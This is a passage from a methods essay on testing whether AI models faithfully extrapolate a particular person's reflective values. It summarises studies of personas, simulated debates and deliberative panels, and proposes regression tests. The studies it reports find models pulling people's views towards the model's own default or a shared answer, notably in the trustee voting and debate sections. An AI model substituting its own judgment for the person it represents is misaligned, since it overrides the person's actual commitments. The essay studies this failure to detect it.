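Nine correct matches are therefore good evidence that the extrapolations carry information from the records. Eight is less convincing, because eight or more would happen by luck in 5.5% of tests. The calculation assumes that the ten pairs contain twenty different people. Each pair counts once, because a judge who has matched Ruth's extrapolation has automatically matched Maureen's. Asking five judges about the same ten pairs gives a more reliable verdict on those pairs, but the sample size is still ten.

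Ten pairs are too few to detect a modest effect. If the extrapolations are personal enough for a judge to match 70% of them correctly, the judge will get nine or more right in only about 15% of ten-pair tests. With 40 pairs, getting at least 28 right by luck is slightly less likely than getting at least nine of ten, but the same judge would get at least 28 right more than half the time. A failed test with ten pairs is therefore only weak evidence that a model is repeating its default.

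As in the stricter reassignment tests, the judge should mainly see pairs of people with the same demographics. Some pairs should also be hard to tell apart, because correctly matching extrapolations to a devout pacifist and a retired general is little evidence that the model noticed what separates two nurses.

### Removing names, style and copied phrases

A judge can also match the texts without considering anyone's values. Ruth's extrapolation might mention her brothers or borrow a phrase she used in an interview. Such clues are legitimate in similar tests of simulated users, because those tests measure imitation. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) showed people a user's posting history and asked them to judge, partly by writing style, which of two responses the user had written. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) instructs its judge to go by "voice, style and behavior".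 In a test of values, however, a model could get a perfect score by writing both women the same compromise in each woman's own words.

Instructions to the judge may help a little. The prompt in *Intent Speaks Louder* (2026), another study of simulated users, tells an AI judge not to reward length, formatting, politeness or the copying of keywords from a profile. It's safer to remove the clues first:

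- Replace names, places, jobs and family details with neutral labels in both the records and the extrapolations.
- Have a second model, which hasn't seen the records, rewrite both extrapolations in the same plain style, at the same length and under the same headings: the decision, the reasons, and what would change the decision.
- Search for any run of four or more words that an extrapolation shares with its record, and for rare single words such as "orchard" or "quarry", and paraphrase them.
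- Split the record, so that the extrapolating model reads one interview and the judge reads another.

Splitting the record gives the strongest protection, because a judge who has read only the second interview can't use a phrase from the first. But both interviews have to touch on the relevant commitments, or the judge will have no basis for a decision.

The second model has moral defaults too, so its rewriting may change the decision, for example by softening "she would refuse to sell" into "she would be reluctant to sell". The tester should compare the decision before and after rewriting and discard any version that changes it.

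To check that the cleaning worked, the tester can have the extrapolating model read each record and write the same partial sale for both women. Once the texts are cleaned, a judge should be unable to match them to the right woman. If the judge still gets nine out of ten such pairs right, clues remain. A simple program that counts shared words is another good check, because it can't interpret a promise and so should do no better than chance.

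### Demographic profiles and the pull towards the group

In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when demographic traits replace a personal record. They sampled 1,000 people from the World Values Survey, a multi-country survey on family, work, religion, politics and other subjects. Seven models each tried to predict those people's answers to 55 questions, five from each of 11 categories.

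The models worked under three conditions. In the first, they received no information about the person. In the second, they received a profile with the person's age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status. In the third, they instead received a conversation between the person and a chatbot about careers or investments. In these synthetic conversations, GPT-5 played the user based on the demographic profile.

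The researchers measured *alignment* by correlating the model's 55 answers with the person's own, then averaging over people. This is a correlation across questions, so a model can do well on it by predicting the average human answer. Their other main measure, the *homogenization rate*, is the share of people for whom the model's answers lie closer to the centre of the person's demographic group than the person's own answers do:

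$$\text{rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{u}\mathbb{1}\big[\lVert m_u-c_g\rVert<\lVert h_u-c_g\rVert\big]$$

Here $m_u$ is the model's set of answers for person $u$, $h_u$ is the person's own set, and $c_g$ is the group's median human answer to each question. The bracket is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 when it doesn't. The rates below are averages over the six traits.

| Model | Alignment, no information | Alignment, profile | Homogenization, profile | Homogenization, dialogue | Traits with a significant group pull |
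|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 28.0% | 19.5% | 1 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 55.3% | 43.8% | 6 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 69.4% | 46.7% | 3 of 6 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 66.9% | 52.4% | 6 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 79.8% | 40.0% | 6 of 6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 80.8% | 32.4% | 6 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 83.2% | 71.7% | 6 of 6 |

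Profiles raised alignment in five of the seven models and also moved those models' answers towards the centres of people's demographic groups. GPT-5.1's answers were closer to the group centre than the person's own answers were for 80.8% of people when the model was given a profile, and for 32.4% when it was given a dialogue.

The last column comes from a *permutation test*. A model that gave everyone the same middling answers would be close to most group centres, so a high homogenization rate alone doesn't show a pull towards a particular group. Zhong and colleagues therefore shuffled the 1,000 people's group labels 10,000 times, recalculating the rate each time. After shuffling, the "over-60s" are a random mix of ages, so any remaining closeness has nothing to do with age. They counted the pull as significant if the rate with the real labels was higher than 95% of the shuffled rates.

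Qwen2.5-7B had a higher rate than QwQ-32B (69.4% against 66.9%), but it passed the test on only three of the six traits, so much of its closeness to the group centres may just be closeness to the middle. For GPT-5.1, the test shows that the groups made a reliable difference, but not how many of the 80.8 percentage points came from them.

### The 50% human baseline

Zhong and colleagues compare these rates with a human baseline, which is how often another person from the same group gave answers closer to the group centre than the original person's. This baseline has to be about 50%, because two people drawn from the same group are equally likely to be the closer one.

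Like the test of whether twins vary as much as people, this standard is fair for simulating a population but wrong for a best guess about an individual. If all you know about Ruth is her demographic profile, your best guess is that she gives the typical answers of people with that profile, and you would guess the same answers for Maureen. Those answers lie close to the group centre, while hardly any real person is typical on all 55 questions. A perfect demographic predictor would therefore have a homogenization rate close to 100%, higher than GPT-5.1's 80.8%.

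Even a predictor with good personal information would score far above 50%, because the best predictions vary less than people do. If those predictions correlated at 0.7 with people's deviations from the group centre, far above the digital twins' correlation in the mega-study, their average squared distance from the centre would be about half that of people's actual answers. If the deviations were also independent across the 55 questions, chance would mostly average out, and nearly everyone's predicted answers would be closer to the centre than their actual ones.

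Much of the homogenization therefore comes from the input, which included only six demographic traits. On another of the paper's measures, more of the error comes from the models. This measure divides the distance between groups in a model's answers by the distance between the same groups in the human data, so a perfect demographic predictor would score about 1. With profiles, QwQ-32B scored 1.77, Qwen2.5-72B 1.46, and DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-7B both about 1.40, so these models exaggerated the differences between groups. GPT-5.1 scored 0.95, so it did not exaggerate them.

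The low rates in the dialogue condition don't show that the models captured individual differences either, because random errors also move answers away from the group centre. Such errors probably explain why Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest rate. When GPT-5.1 received dialogues instead of profiles, its alignment fell from 0.613 to 0.539 (careers) and 0.574 (investments), both below the 0.584 it achieved with no information about the person.

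Invented details in the dialogues may explain this. In one, a 57-year-old clerical worker in Serbia asks which short certificates would raise his pay fastest. His age, job and country come from a real survey respondent, but GPT-5 generated the question. The added detail could make a model's answers less like those of a typical Serbian clerk without making them more like the real man's. For GPT-5.1, the homogenization rate was still 80.5% after three turns of a career dialogue but fell to 23.6% after five, although the extra turns added nothing more from his survey answers.

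Zhong and colleagues also tried 80 real conversations between people and chatbots. Three of four models gave answers further from the group centre with these conversations than with profiles. This result is more encouraging because real conversations can contain real personal information, but the study still measured distance from the group, not closeness to the person.

In a small additional experiment, GPT-5.1 received both the profile and some statements of the person's own values, such as that the person strongly values family. The rate rose from 81.4% to 93.3%. The paper suggests that the statements reinforced the demographic stereotype. But the rate could also have risen because the statements helped the model make fewer random errors, and the paper doesn't report whether alignment improved.

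Their data also include a version of the comparison between people and reruns. For each person, they measured the distance between the model's answers with the profile and with the dialogue, then divided it by the distance to the dialogue answers for other people chosen at random. A ratio of 1 means that the model's two sets of answers for one person differ as much as its answers for two strangers. GPT-5.1 scored 0.85 with career dialogues and 0.82 with investment dialogues. QwQ-32B scored 0.78 and 0.72, even though its answers were pulled strongly towards group centres. Only demographic facts connected a person's profile to their dialogue, so a model that only stereotyped could pass this test. Ruth therefore has to be distinguishable from Maureen as well as from a random stranger.

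All of this evidence concerns what people say in surveys now, and calculating a homogenization rate for reflective views requires knowing the group's centre. Comparing two people with the same demographics doesn't, because the best guess from demographics is the same for both wherever the centre lies.

### Whether a persona reverses a moral verdict

Distance doesn't show whether the model reaches different conclusions for two people. It might recommend the same action to both but sound less certain for one. Research on personas gives some idea of how often this happens, although a persona contains much less detail than a personal record and the researchers didn't ask the models to reflect.

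In one large study, personas mostly changed the strength of a model's verdict, not its direction. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) gave four models 131 disputes from an online forum on which human readers were evenly divided. The models rated who was to blame from 1 (the post's author) to 5 (the other people) while playing 500 personas that combined age, gender, country, class, political ideology and personality. For GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, every persona group's average was below the midpoint of 3, which means it leaned toward blaming the author. Authoritarian-right personas blamed the author most and libertarian-left personas least. Qwen3 more often blamed the other people.

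Group averages can hide reversals on particular disputes. The researchers found enough pairs of personas with conflicting verdicts to stage debates between them. The verdict also changed direction when they made the model a party to the dispute, with GPT-4o averaging 3.30 as the author and 1.82 as the author's opponent. "Answer as Ruth" and "say what Ruth would conclude" might therefore produce different extrapolations, so a tester should use the same wording for both members of a pair.

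How much a persona changes a model's answers also depends on the value being measured. In *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and Cho (2024) gave seven models 200 random personas and two values questionnaires with six-point scales. Around 90% of answers to questions about harm and fairness fell on two neighbouring points of the scale, compared with 62–68% for loyalty, authority and purity. In three of the models, the average score for tradition rose from 2.48 for non-religious personas to 4.32 for Orthodox Christian ones, but religion had only a small effect on universalism, which includes concern for everyone's welfare.

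Lee and colleagues attribute the stability on harm and fairness to the models' training. People also mostly agree that hurting a defenceless animal is wrong, and without human answers for comparison it's hard to say how much of the stability is a fault. Still, the pattern suggests that some test pairs should differ over how much weight to give to preventing harm, not just over religion or tradition, where models' answers shift easily and perhaps stereotypically.

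Models can also reverse a verdict when people wouldn't. The Moral Machine experiment asked millions of people whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, put 10,000 such scenarios to three models under seven pairs of opposing personas, such as older and younger or conservative and progressive. For each persona, they calculated how strongly nine factors affected the choice, on a scale from −1 to 1, and measured the distance between opposing personas as

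$$d=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{9}(a_i-b_i)^2}$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the effects of factor $i$ under the two personas. Conservative and progressive people made similar choices in the human data, and no demographic group reversed the overall human preference on any factor. GPT-4o's conservative and progressive personas were 0.48 apart, an unusually large distance for that model. With a progressive persona, its usual preference for saving people of higher social status turned into a preference against them.

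The model had only a political label to go on, and it exaggerated what the label implies. A tester who rewarded distance alone would have counted this as a success. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 are old models, and current ones may behave differently, but the risk is a good reason to include pairs like Ruth and Daniel, who share the same commitments under different labels.

For each pair, the tester should record the distance between the two people's scores and which action the model recommends to each person. Suppose the model gives Ruth 33 and Maureen 49 on the land question. The scores are in the right order and 16 points apart, and a judge might match them every time. But both are on the keeping side of 50, so Maureen, who thinks her promise ended when her father died, gets the same advice as Ruth.

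## Testing the reflection step against real changes of mind

A model might predict Ruth's and Maureen's present answers perfectly and still predict that both women would reach the same answer after reflection. To predict what someone would think after reflection, a model has to be able to depart from even a good record, which would be a mistake when predicting what they think now. The record seldom shows which way the person would go, so the prediction depends more on the prior, which may be the model default.

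### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists call a representative a *delegate* if they vote as their constituents would, and a *trustee* if they vote for what they judge to be in their constituents' interest. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and a smaller model from each developer play both roles. GPT-4o first wrote short biographies of 100 invented American voters. The models then voted on their behalf on ten contested issues, such as immigration and the minimum wage, and on five issues where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and fluoride in drinking water. Every issue appeared as two opposing statements.

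As a delegate, a model simply predicted the person's vote. As a trustee, it scored from 0 to 100 how good each outcome would be for the person in the short term and in the long term. The researchers combined the scores as

$$U = \alpha\, u_{\text{short}} + (1-\alpha)\, u_{\text{long}}$$

and counted a vote for the outcome with the higher $U$. Lowering $\alpha$ gives the long term more weight. (A second version used scores for six five-year periods.) They also measured each model's default by asking whether it would support the policy, with no voter in the prompt.

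On contested issues, votes agreed with the model's default more often when the model acted as a long-term trustee.

| Model | Agreement with its default as delegate | As long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

Most of this movement came from voters who had started far from the default. Votes cast on behalf of Republicans matched the default 19% of the time under delegates and about 62% under long-term trustees, while those cast on behalf of Democrats went from 92% to 86%. The gap between the parties shrank from 73 points to about 24, although the biographies hadn't changed.

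On the settled issues, votes generally moved towards the experts' views. Support for restricting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75% to nearly 100%. Fulay and colleagues see this as a benefit to weigh against the trustees' bias. But the models' defaults already matched the experts in 39 of 40 cases (ten statements for each of four models), so a shift towards the experts would look just like a shift towards the default. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need settled questions on which the model's default is wrong.

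The smaller models also gave contradictory answers. As a trustee, GPT-4o mini voted on behalf of every voter to allow genetically modified food, but also supported the opposite statement 97% of the time. It may have scored almost any proposal as an improvement, which testers can detect by also asking about the opposite of each proposal.

What would make someone better off can also differ from what they would value after reflection. One of the invented voters, Margaret, is a Republican in poor health who believes in self-reliance. As her delegate, GPT-4o voted against a government pension for everyone over 65. As her trustee, it scored her long-term benefit at 90 with the pension and 40 without it, because she needs the money. After reflection, Margaret might agree, or she might decide that self-reliance matters more to her than a comfortable old age. The trustee prompt contains no question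 about which she would decide.

### Groups that end in the same place

*Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues, 2024) had already found this kind of drift in simulated debates. Models played a Republican, a Democrat and an unaffiliated participant whose views represented the model's default. In debates with GPT-3.5, when the unaffiliated participant leaned one way, the partisan on the other side gave up much of their position. When the unaffiliated participant had no leaning, the partisans tended to converge near the middle. The drift towards the model's leaning remained when the unaffiliated participant was absent, so that participant's arguments can't explain it.

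According to a later study, *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), like-minded agents in these experiments kept their views or moved towards the centre, instead of becoming more extreme as they would have in an echo chamber.

In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) repeated the debates with newer models and added controls to find out what causes the movement. They used 640 synthetic profiles of Korean citizens, each with demographic traits and a short life story. Six models, including GPT-6-sol, DeepSeek-V4.1 and Claude Haiku 5.5, played these citizens and chose one of two positions on each of eight policy questions. The researchers put these simulated citizens, or *agents*, in groups of six, usually with three on each side. Each agent wrote one statement per round for three rounds and could read everything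 the others had written. A private survey recorded the agents' positions before the debate and after each round.

Between 35% and 50% of agents changed sides. With GPT-6-sol, groups ended close together on six of seven questions, whether they began evenly split or unanimous for either position. On the eighth question, too few agents took one side to form balanced groups. Some groups ended with a majority for a position that none of their members had held at the start.

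The agents changed sides about as often when they had nobody to debate. In a control that Jang and colleagues call a *sealed monologue*, each agent could see only its own earlier statements. Across the six models, 39–44% of agents changed sides in monologues, compared with 41–50% in debates, and in five of the models the final balance between sides was nearly the same. Other agents had a small effect, mostly on the question that divided the agents most evenly. When the researchers repeated the survey without letting the agents write anything, the groups stayed near an even split, although 16% of answers changed. Much of the change therefore seems to come from writing about the question, whether or not anyone replies.

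The table gives the percentage of GPT-6-sol's answers that favoured the first position named in each row. The last three columns come from the Korean public and from groups that started evenly split.

| Question | No persona | All personas before debate | Korean public | After debate | After monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment over economic growth | 100 | 90 | 68 | 95 | 95 |
| Penalties over voluntary efforts | 18 | 43 | 54 | 42 | 33 |
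| Climate adaptation over energy transition | 1 | 97 | 70 | 99 | 100 |
| Renewables over recycling technology | 100 | 12 | 51 | 25 | 24 |
| Childcare over better teaching | 100 | 79 | 58 | 93 | 97 |
| Tax benefits over cash for families | 0 | 11 | 56 | 1 | 1 |
| Easier housing loans over reserved homes | 49 | 98 | 53 | 95 | 93 |

On four of the seven questions, the groups ended on the same side as the model default. On both climate questions, they ended on the opposite side, close to the answers the model gave when playing Korean citizens. With no persona, GPT-6-sol almost always put the energy transition first, but nearly every agent ended up favouring adaptation. A tester who compared these endpoints only with the default would wrongly conclude that the model hadn't imposed anything. The shared endpoint came from what the model writes for citizens in general, so testers need to compare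 Ruth's extrapolation with those of many other people as well as with the default.

Transcripts are a poor guide to whether anyone changed their mind. When two other models rated the quality of GPT-6-sol's debates, groups in which no agent changed sides scored about as well as ordinary groups on giving reasons, and higher on showing respect and replying to others. An account of Ruth's reflection could likewise discuss every argument carefully even if the reflection it describes had no effect on the conclusion.

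### A one-line reminder

Jang and colleagues could almost stop agents from changing sides by restating their position. Without a reminder of their starting view, about half of GPT-6-sol's agents changed sides. When the prompt for the first statement included one line saying which side the agent supported, only 0–1% did, depending on how the researchers had assigned the side. The reminder had less effect in some models, and up to 27% of Claude Haiku 5.5's agents still changed sides.

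One line had about the same effect as having the agent argue for its side in an opening statement. In a separate experiment with opening statements, removing the agent's own statements from the text it saw before the survey brought the movement back to 47%. Removing those of another agent on the same side had no effect. The researchers can't tell whether the model was staying consistent, persuading itself, or treating the line as an instruction.

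This matters for personal records because a record may state someone's current view once, several times or only by implication. If Ruth's record includes "I would never sell the land", the model may predict that she would not change her mind. If the same conviction appears only in the story about her husband's workshop, the model may predict that she would soon agree to sell. Neither prediction would be much evidence of how firmly she holds that conviction.

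### A real panel on two nuclear reactors

In 2017, South Korea asked a panel of citizens whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Jang and colleagues used surveys of the panel taken before it received information, after it had read study materials and heard presentations, and after a three-day session with experts and moderators. They gave each model the age, sex, province, occupation and party of 498 real respondents from the first survey. The resulting agents read a short summary of each side's case and then debated in groups of six.

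The table shows the percentage in favour of resuming construction among those who chose a side.

| | At first | After information | After discussion | After monologue | After discussion, first view restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 51.4 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 | 52.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 | 53.8 |
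| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 | 43.2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 | 51.8 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 | 52.8 |

The real panel became slightly more favourable to construction after the information stage, while five of the six models became less favourable. After the debates, most agents in all six models favoured halting construction, including Qwen's, which had started at 89% for resuming. The monologues produced similar majorities.

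Jang and colleagues didn't measure how the models answer questions about these reactors with no persona, so their results don't show that the agents returned to the models' own opinion of nuclear power. The climate questions also show that the default can be on the other side. Another possible cause is the summaries, which were only about 340 Korean characters each. The case for halting included Fukushima and the 3.8 million people living within 30 kilometres of the site. The panel had far more material and could question experts.

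The models' knowledge of the real result doesn't explain the difference. All six models correctly answered that the panel had recommended resuming construction. When the researchers gave the plant a fictional name, no model came more than two points closer to the panel, and three moved further away.

Many undecided panelists also chose a side, which the stable percentages don't show. The undecided share fell from 35.8% in the first survey to 3.3% by the end. Among the whole panel, support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting rose from about 28% to 39%. A model that copied everyone's first answer would have come within about two points of the final figure for people who chose a side, much closer than any of the simulations, but it would have left more than a third of the panel undecided.

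In the last column of the table, agents received their real respondent's first answer, and the results came closer to the panel's, mostly because agents repeated the answer they were given. Where that answer differed from the side an agent had chosen after the summaries, 88–100% of agents ended up with the respondent's answer.

### Briefings about political opponents

Another real deliberation, America in One Room, brought together 526 registered voters in 2019. In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) compared the voters' changes of opinion with those of models playing the same people. The models received 13 demographic facts about each voter, including party, and answered questions before and after reading balanced policy briefings. When they answered again, they didn't see their first answers.

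Five questions were about people on the other side of politics. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how much they agreed with statements such as "They are not thinking clearly." The table shows the average change.

| | Average change |
|---|---|
| Real voters | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |

Wali and Tayyab call GPT-5.1's result a reversal because its personas became more hostile while the voters became less hostile. The Gemini, Claude and Llama personas also became less hostile, but by five to seven times as much as the voters, and DeepSeek's barely changed.

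The size of the overshoot is doubtful. One of the five statements credits opponents with good reasons, so a higher score on it means less hostility. The voters' agreement with it rose by 1.01, which cancels much of the fall on the other four when all five scores are averaged. On the four hostile statements alone, the voters' average change was about −0.52 and Gemini's was about −1.67, roughly three times as large. GPT-5.1 still moved in the opposite direction, with an increase of about 0.65.

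In a control test, GPT-5.1 and Gemini each changed by an average of −0.75 after reading about pasta, gardening or chess instead of politics. Wali and Tayyab take this to show that political content causes GPT-5.1's reversal. The control also suggests that more than half of Gemini's apparent response to the briefings would have happened with any text. Testers can't tell from a before-and-after comparison that a model responded to an argument unless they also run the comparison with text that contains no argument.

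The voters talked in small moderated groups and attended sessions with competing experts, while the models in the main experiment only read the briefings. Meeting political opponents in person may therefore explain part of the difference. An exploratory version of the experiment gave the models written statements from other simulated participants, which reduced GPT-5.1's reversal but increased Gemini's overshoot.

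The average change is also a poor guide to how any one voter changed. On these five questions, voters' answers changed by an average of 2.09 points ignoring direction, about ten times the size of the average net change of −0.21. Some of that is ordinary variation, but some voters evidently became more hostile and others less. A model that lowered everyone's score by 0.21 would match the average exactly without predicting who changed their mind.

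### Predicting whether one argument works

The online forum ChangeMyView offers evidence about individuals. People post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and publicly mark any reply that changed their view. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the poster's view and one that hadn't. Eight models read the original post and one reply, then judged, as if they were the poster, whether the reply had changed their mind.

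The models were wrong in 41–46% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.079 and 0.178. Some models changed position too rarely and others too often, but they agreed with one another considerably more than with the posters. They did about equally badly on questions of fact, policy and value.

Posters were more likely to change their minds when a reply introduced words and ideas that weren't in the original post, while models favoured replies that stayed close to the post. If the same is true for extrapolation, a model may underestimate how much Ruth would be moved by a consideration that never came up in her interviews.

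The forum's labels are imperfect, since a poster might ignore a good reply or reward one out of politeness. Most posters probably also have more relevant views than they write down. Even so, this is one of the few tests in which a model has to predict a particular person's response to a particular argument. The best result came from GPT-5.5, a recent model, which was only about 59% accurate.

### A start-and-default test

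A tester can find out how much an extrapolation depends on the person's starting view, and how much on the model's default, by varying the starting view while keeping the arguments fixed. The tester doesn't need to know the right endpoint.

The closest precedent is Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*. They had pairs of agents discuss 12 topics for five rounds from every combination of five starting opinions. They then estimated what moved each agent. Without the terms for a bias towards agreeing, a bias towards the first speaker's opinion and the fading of each effect over time, their equation is

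$$\text{change in } x_i = \alpha\,(x_j - x_i) + \beta\,(m - x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is the agent's opinion, $x_j$ is its partner's, and $m$ is an opinion towards which the model pulls everyone. In most of the six models, the pull towards $m$ had a larger effect than the partner did, and $m$ largely matched what the model answered when asked alone. Fine-tuning one model on climate messages with a strong opinion moved $m$ in the same direction.

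A small pull can add up over a long reflection. If $\beta$ stays constant, the average of the two agents' opinions keeps a share $(1-\beta)^n$ of its original distance from $m$ after $n$ steps. With a pull of 10% per step, about 12% of that distance is left after 20 steps. Brockers and colleagues found that the effects faded after the first few rounds, so this calculation exaggerates the total pull in their discussions. It is still a good reason to check long reflections at several points, because they may reflect less of the person's own views than short ones.

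For a single person, a simple version of the equation relates the endpoint $E$ to the starting view $S$ and the default $D$:

$$E = bS + cD + (1-b-c)\,T$$

Here $T$ is where the arguments lead regardless of the starting view or the default, and $b$ and $c$ are the weights to estimate. Suppose a tester writes two versions of Ruth's record, one that puts her present answer at 10 and another that puts it at 90. Both versions go to two models, whose defaults on the land question are 50 and 20, along with identical arguments. These are the (invented) endpoints:

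| | Ruth starts at 10 | Ruth starts at 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Model with default 50 | 46 | 62 |
| Model with default 20 | 28 | 44 |

Moving the start by 80 points moves the endpoint by 16, so $b = 16/80 = 0.2$. Moving the default by 30 points moves the endpoint by 18, so $c = 18/30 = 0.6$. The remaining weight is 0.2, which puts $T$ at 70. In this example, the model's default affects Ruth's reflective answer three times as much as her own starting view does.

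One model is enough to estimate $b$, but not to separate $c$ from the effect of the arguments. A low $b$ doesn't prove substitution, since good arguments might bring everyone to the same answer. In that case, though, $c$ should be close to zero. It is hard to find two models that have different defaults but otherwise respond to arguments in the same way. Repeating the test on many questions helps, since each model's endpoints should then lean towards its own default, sometimes upwards and sometimes downwards. Fine-tuning two copies of the same model towards opposite answers would be cleaner still, though the training might change more than the default.

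The number of runs needed is modest. If single runs have a standard deviation of 10 and the tester averages 20 for each start, the standard error of $b$ is

$$\frac{10\sqrt{2/20}}{80} \approx 0.04$$

Estimates of $c$ are less precise because defaults rarely differ by as much as 80 points.

Keeping the arguments fixed includes keeping their order and supposed source the same. In the Shin-Kori experiments, Jang and colleagues gave agents the same counterargument under different labels. GPT-6-sol's agents switched sides 93% of the time when the counterargument was attributed to their own last statement, 75% when it had no label, 34% when it was attributed to an expert, and 18% when it was attributed to another participant. If one version of the test attributes an argument to Ruth's sister and another attributes it to Ruth herself, the label could easily affect the endpoint more than the starting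 view does.

The tester should add a few controls:

- Replace the arguments with irrelevant text of the same length. If the endpoint stays the same, the arguments didn't produce it.
- Let the model write its reflection without any supplied arguments, as in a sealed monologue.
- Run the same arguments for a hundred unrelated people and use their average endpoint as a second value of $D$. This checks for a shared answer that differs from the told-nothing default, as on the Korean climate questions.
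- State Ruth's view once in the record, then repeat it just before the question, and compare the two values of $b$.

For GPT-6-sol, one repeated line moved agents from nearly ignoring their starting view to nearly always keeping it, so $b$ went from around 0 to around 1 on most questions. If that happens with Ruth's record, the tester can't use either value to estimate how firmly she holds her view.

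### When a model only repeats the stated view

An extrapolation that always returns the person's present answer involves no reflection, even though a value of $b$ near 1 looks respectful. Under it, Fred would still want box A after learning that the diamond is in box B. Such an extrapolation would also do well in many of the tests for personal views, because present answers differ between people and a judge can easily match a repeated answer to the right record.

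To catch this, a tester can add considerations whose effect follows from the person's existing commitments. Suppose Ruth's father left a letter releasing her from the promise. A living person can release someone from a promise, so on Ruth's view her father can too, and she loses her main reason for keeping the land. Maureen thought the promise had already ended, so the letter should make little difference to her.

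| What the tester adds | Expected change for Ruth | Expected change for Maureen |
|---|---|---|
| The father's letter | Towards selling | Little or none |
| Evidence that the money would buy far fewer nets | Little, while she feels bound to keep the land | Away from selling to fund nets |
| An article about pasta | None | None |
| A line repeating her present view | None | None |

A model that only repeats stated views will miss the effect of the letter. A model that defaults to its own compromise may also show no change, since it was already recommending a partial sale to both women. The tester can tell the two models apart by the answers they give before the letter arrives. Ruth might still keep the land after reading the letter because she has come to love it, but the model should then give that as her reason and stop citing the promise.

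These tests cover only reflection that draws out what someone already believes. They can't show how Ruth would respond to a philosopher who argues that the dead can't hold anyone to anything, because her existing commitments don't determine her response. Looking at how real people respond to such arguments helps.

### What a real deliberation can check

A real deliberation shows what people concluded under particular conditions rather than what they would think after ideal reflection. The Shin-Kori panel spent three days together with one set of experts, moderators and study materials. With other experts or another month, some members might have decided differently. People can also change their minds because they are tired or want to fit in. If a model predicts a different result, that alone doesn't show that it is wrong about the participants' reflective views, but the deliberation can't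 count as evidence for the model either.

History has the same limitation. Society in Silico's *Simulating Values*, a self-published chapter, proposes testing models on past changes in public values and then projecting those changes forward. GPT-4o's forecasts of 17 American survey measures for 2024 were off by 4.8 percentage points on average, compared with 7.2 for extending the trend. But it missed a fall in acceptance of same-sex relations from 72% to 55%, and the chapter leaves open whether the fall was real or came from changes to the survey. Public values can also change without anyone reflecting, because older people die and younger ones reach adulthood.

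Deliberations are more useful for checking how reflection works than for supplying correct answers. Researchers could estimate $b$ for real people by comparing their answers before and after deliberation, then compare it with a model's $b$. They would have to correct for noise in the answers. If 61% of the variation in a single answer is stable, as in the earlier retest data, people who never changed their minds would still show a slope of 0.61. An observed slope of 0.5 would therefore correspond to a corrected $b$ of about $0.5/0.61 \approx 0.82$. A model with a $b$ of 0.2 would be changing people's answers far too much, at least for that kind of deliberation.

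A better test would compare predicted and actual changes for each person. Researchers would interview people, record their present answers, and give everyone the same facts and arguments over the same week. The model would get the interviews and the same material, and predict how each person's answers would change. Two simple baselines would be that nobody changes and that everyone changes by the average amount. To show that it can predict individual changes, the model has to beat both baselines, and its predictions should fit worse when reassigned to other people.

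Changes are harder to predict than answers because they contain noise from both surveys. Suppose noise makes up 39% of the variation in a single answer, and real changes of mind vary by an amount equal to 20%. The observed changes then contain 78 parts noise and 20 parts real change, so even a perfect predictor of the real changes could explain only

$$\frac{20}{20 + 2 \times 39} \approx 20\%$$

of the variation. Asking each question twice before the week and twice after it would raise this to about 34%, if the noise in the repeated answers is independent.

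The participants shouldn't see the model's predictions before they finish, since reading a fluent prediction of their own future opinions could help make it come true. Running the week with several separate groups would also be useful. If people with similar records end up with very different views in different groups, the model's extrapolation for any one of them should show that spread. A single confident answer would be a mistake even if it happened to match the views that person's group reached.

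## Finding uncommon commitments that have been lost

A model can correctly predict how people change their minds on average and still lose the views that make particular people unusual. An *uncommon commitment* is a value or moral judgment that is rare in general or unusual for the person's own group. These views are furthest from what a model would predict without a record of the person, so they change the most when the model pulls everyone towards a common answer.

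### How the loss grows with distance

Suppose a model gives the evidence about a person a weight of $w = 0.4$ and its own default a weight of 0.6. By the shrinkage formula, its error is

$$|\text{prediction} - \text{personal view}| = (1-w)\,|\text{default} - \text{personal view}|$$

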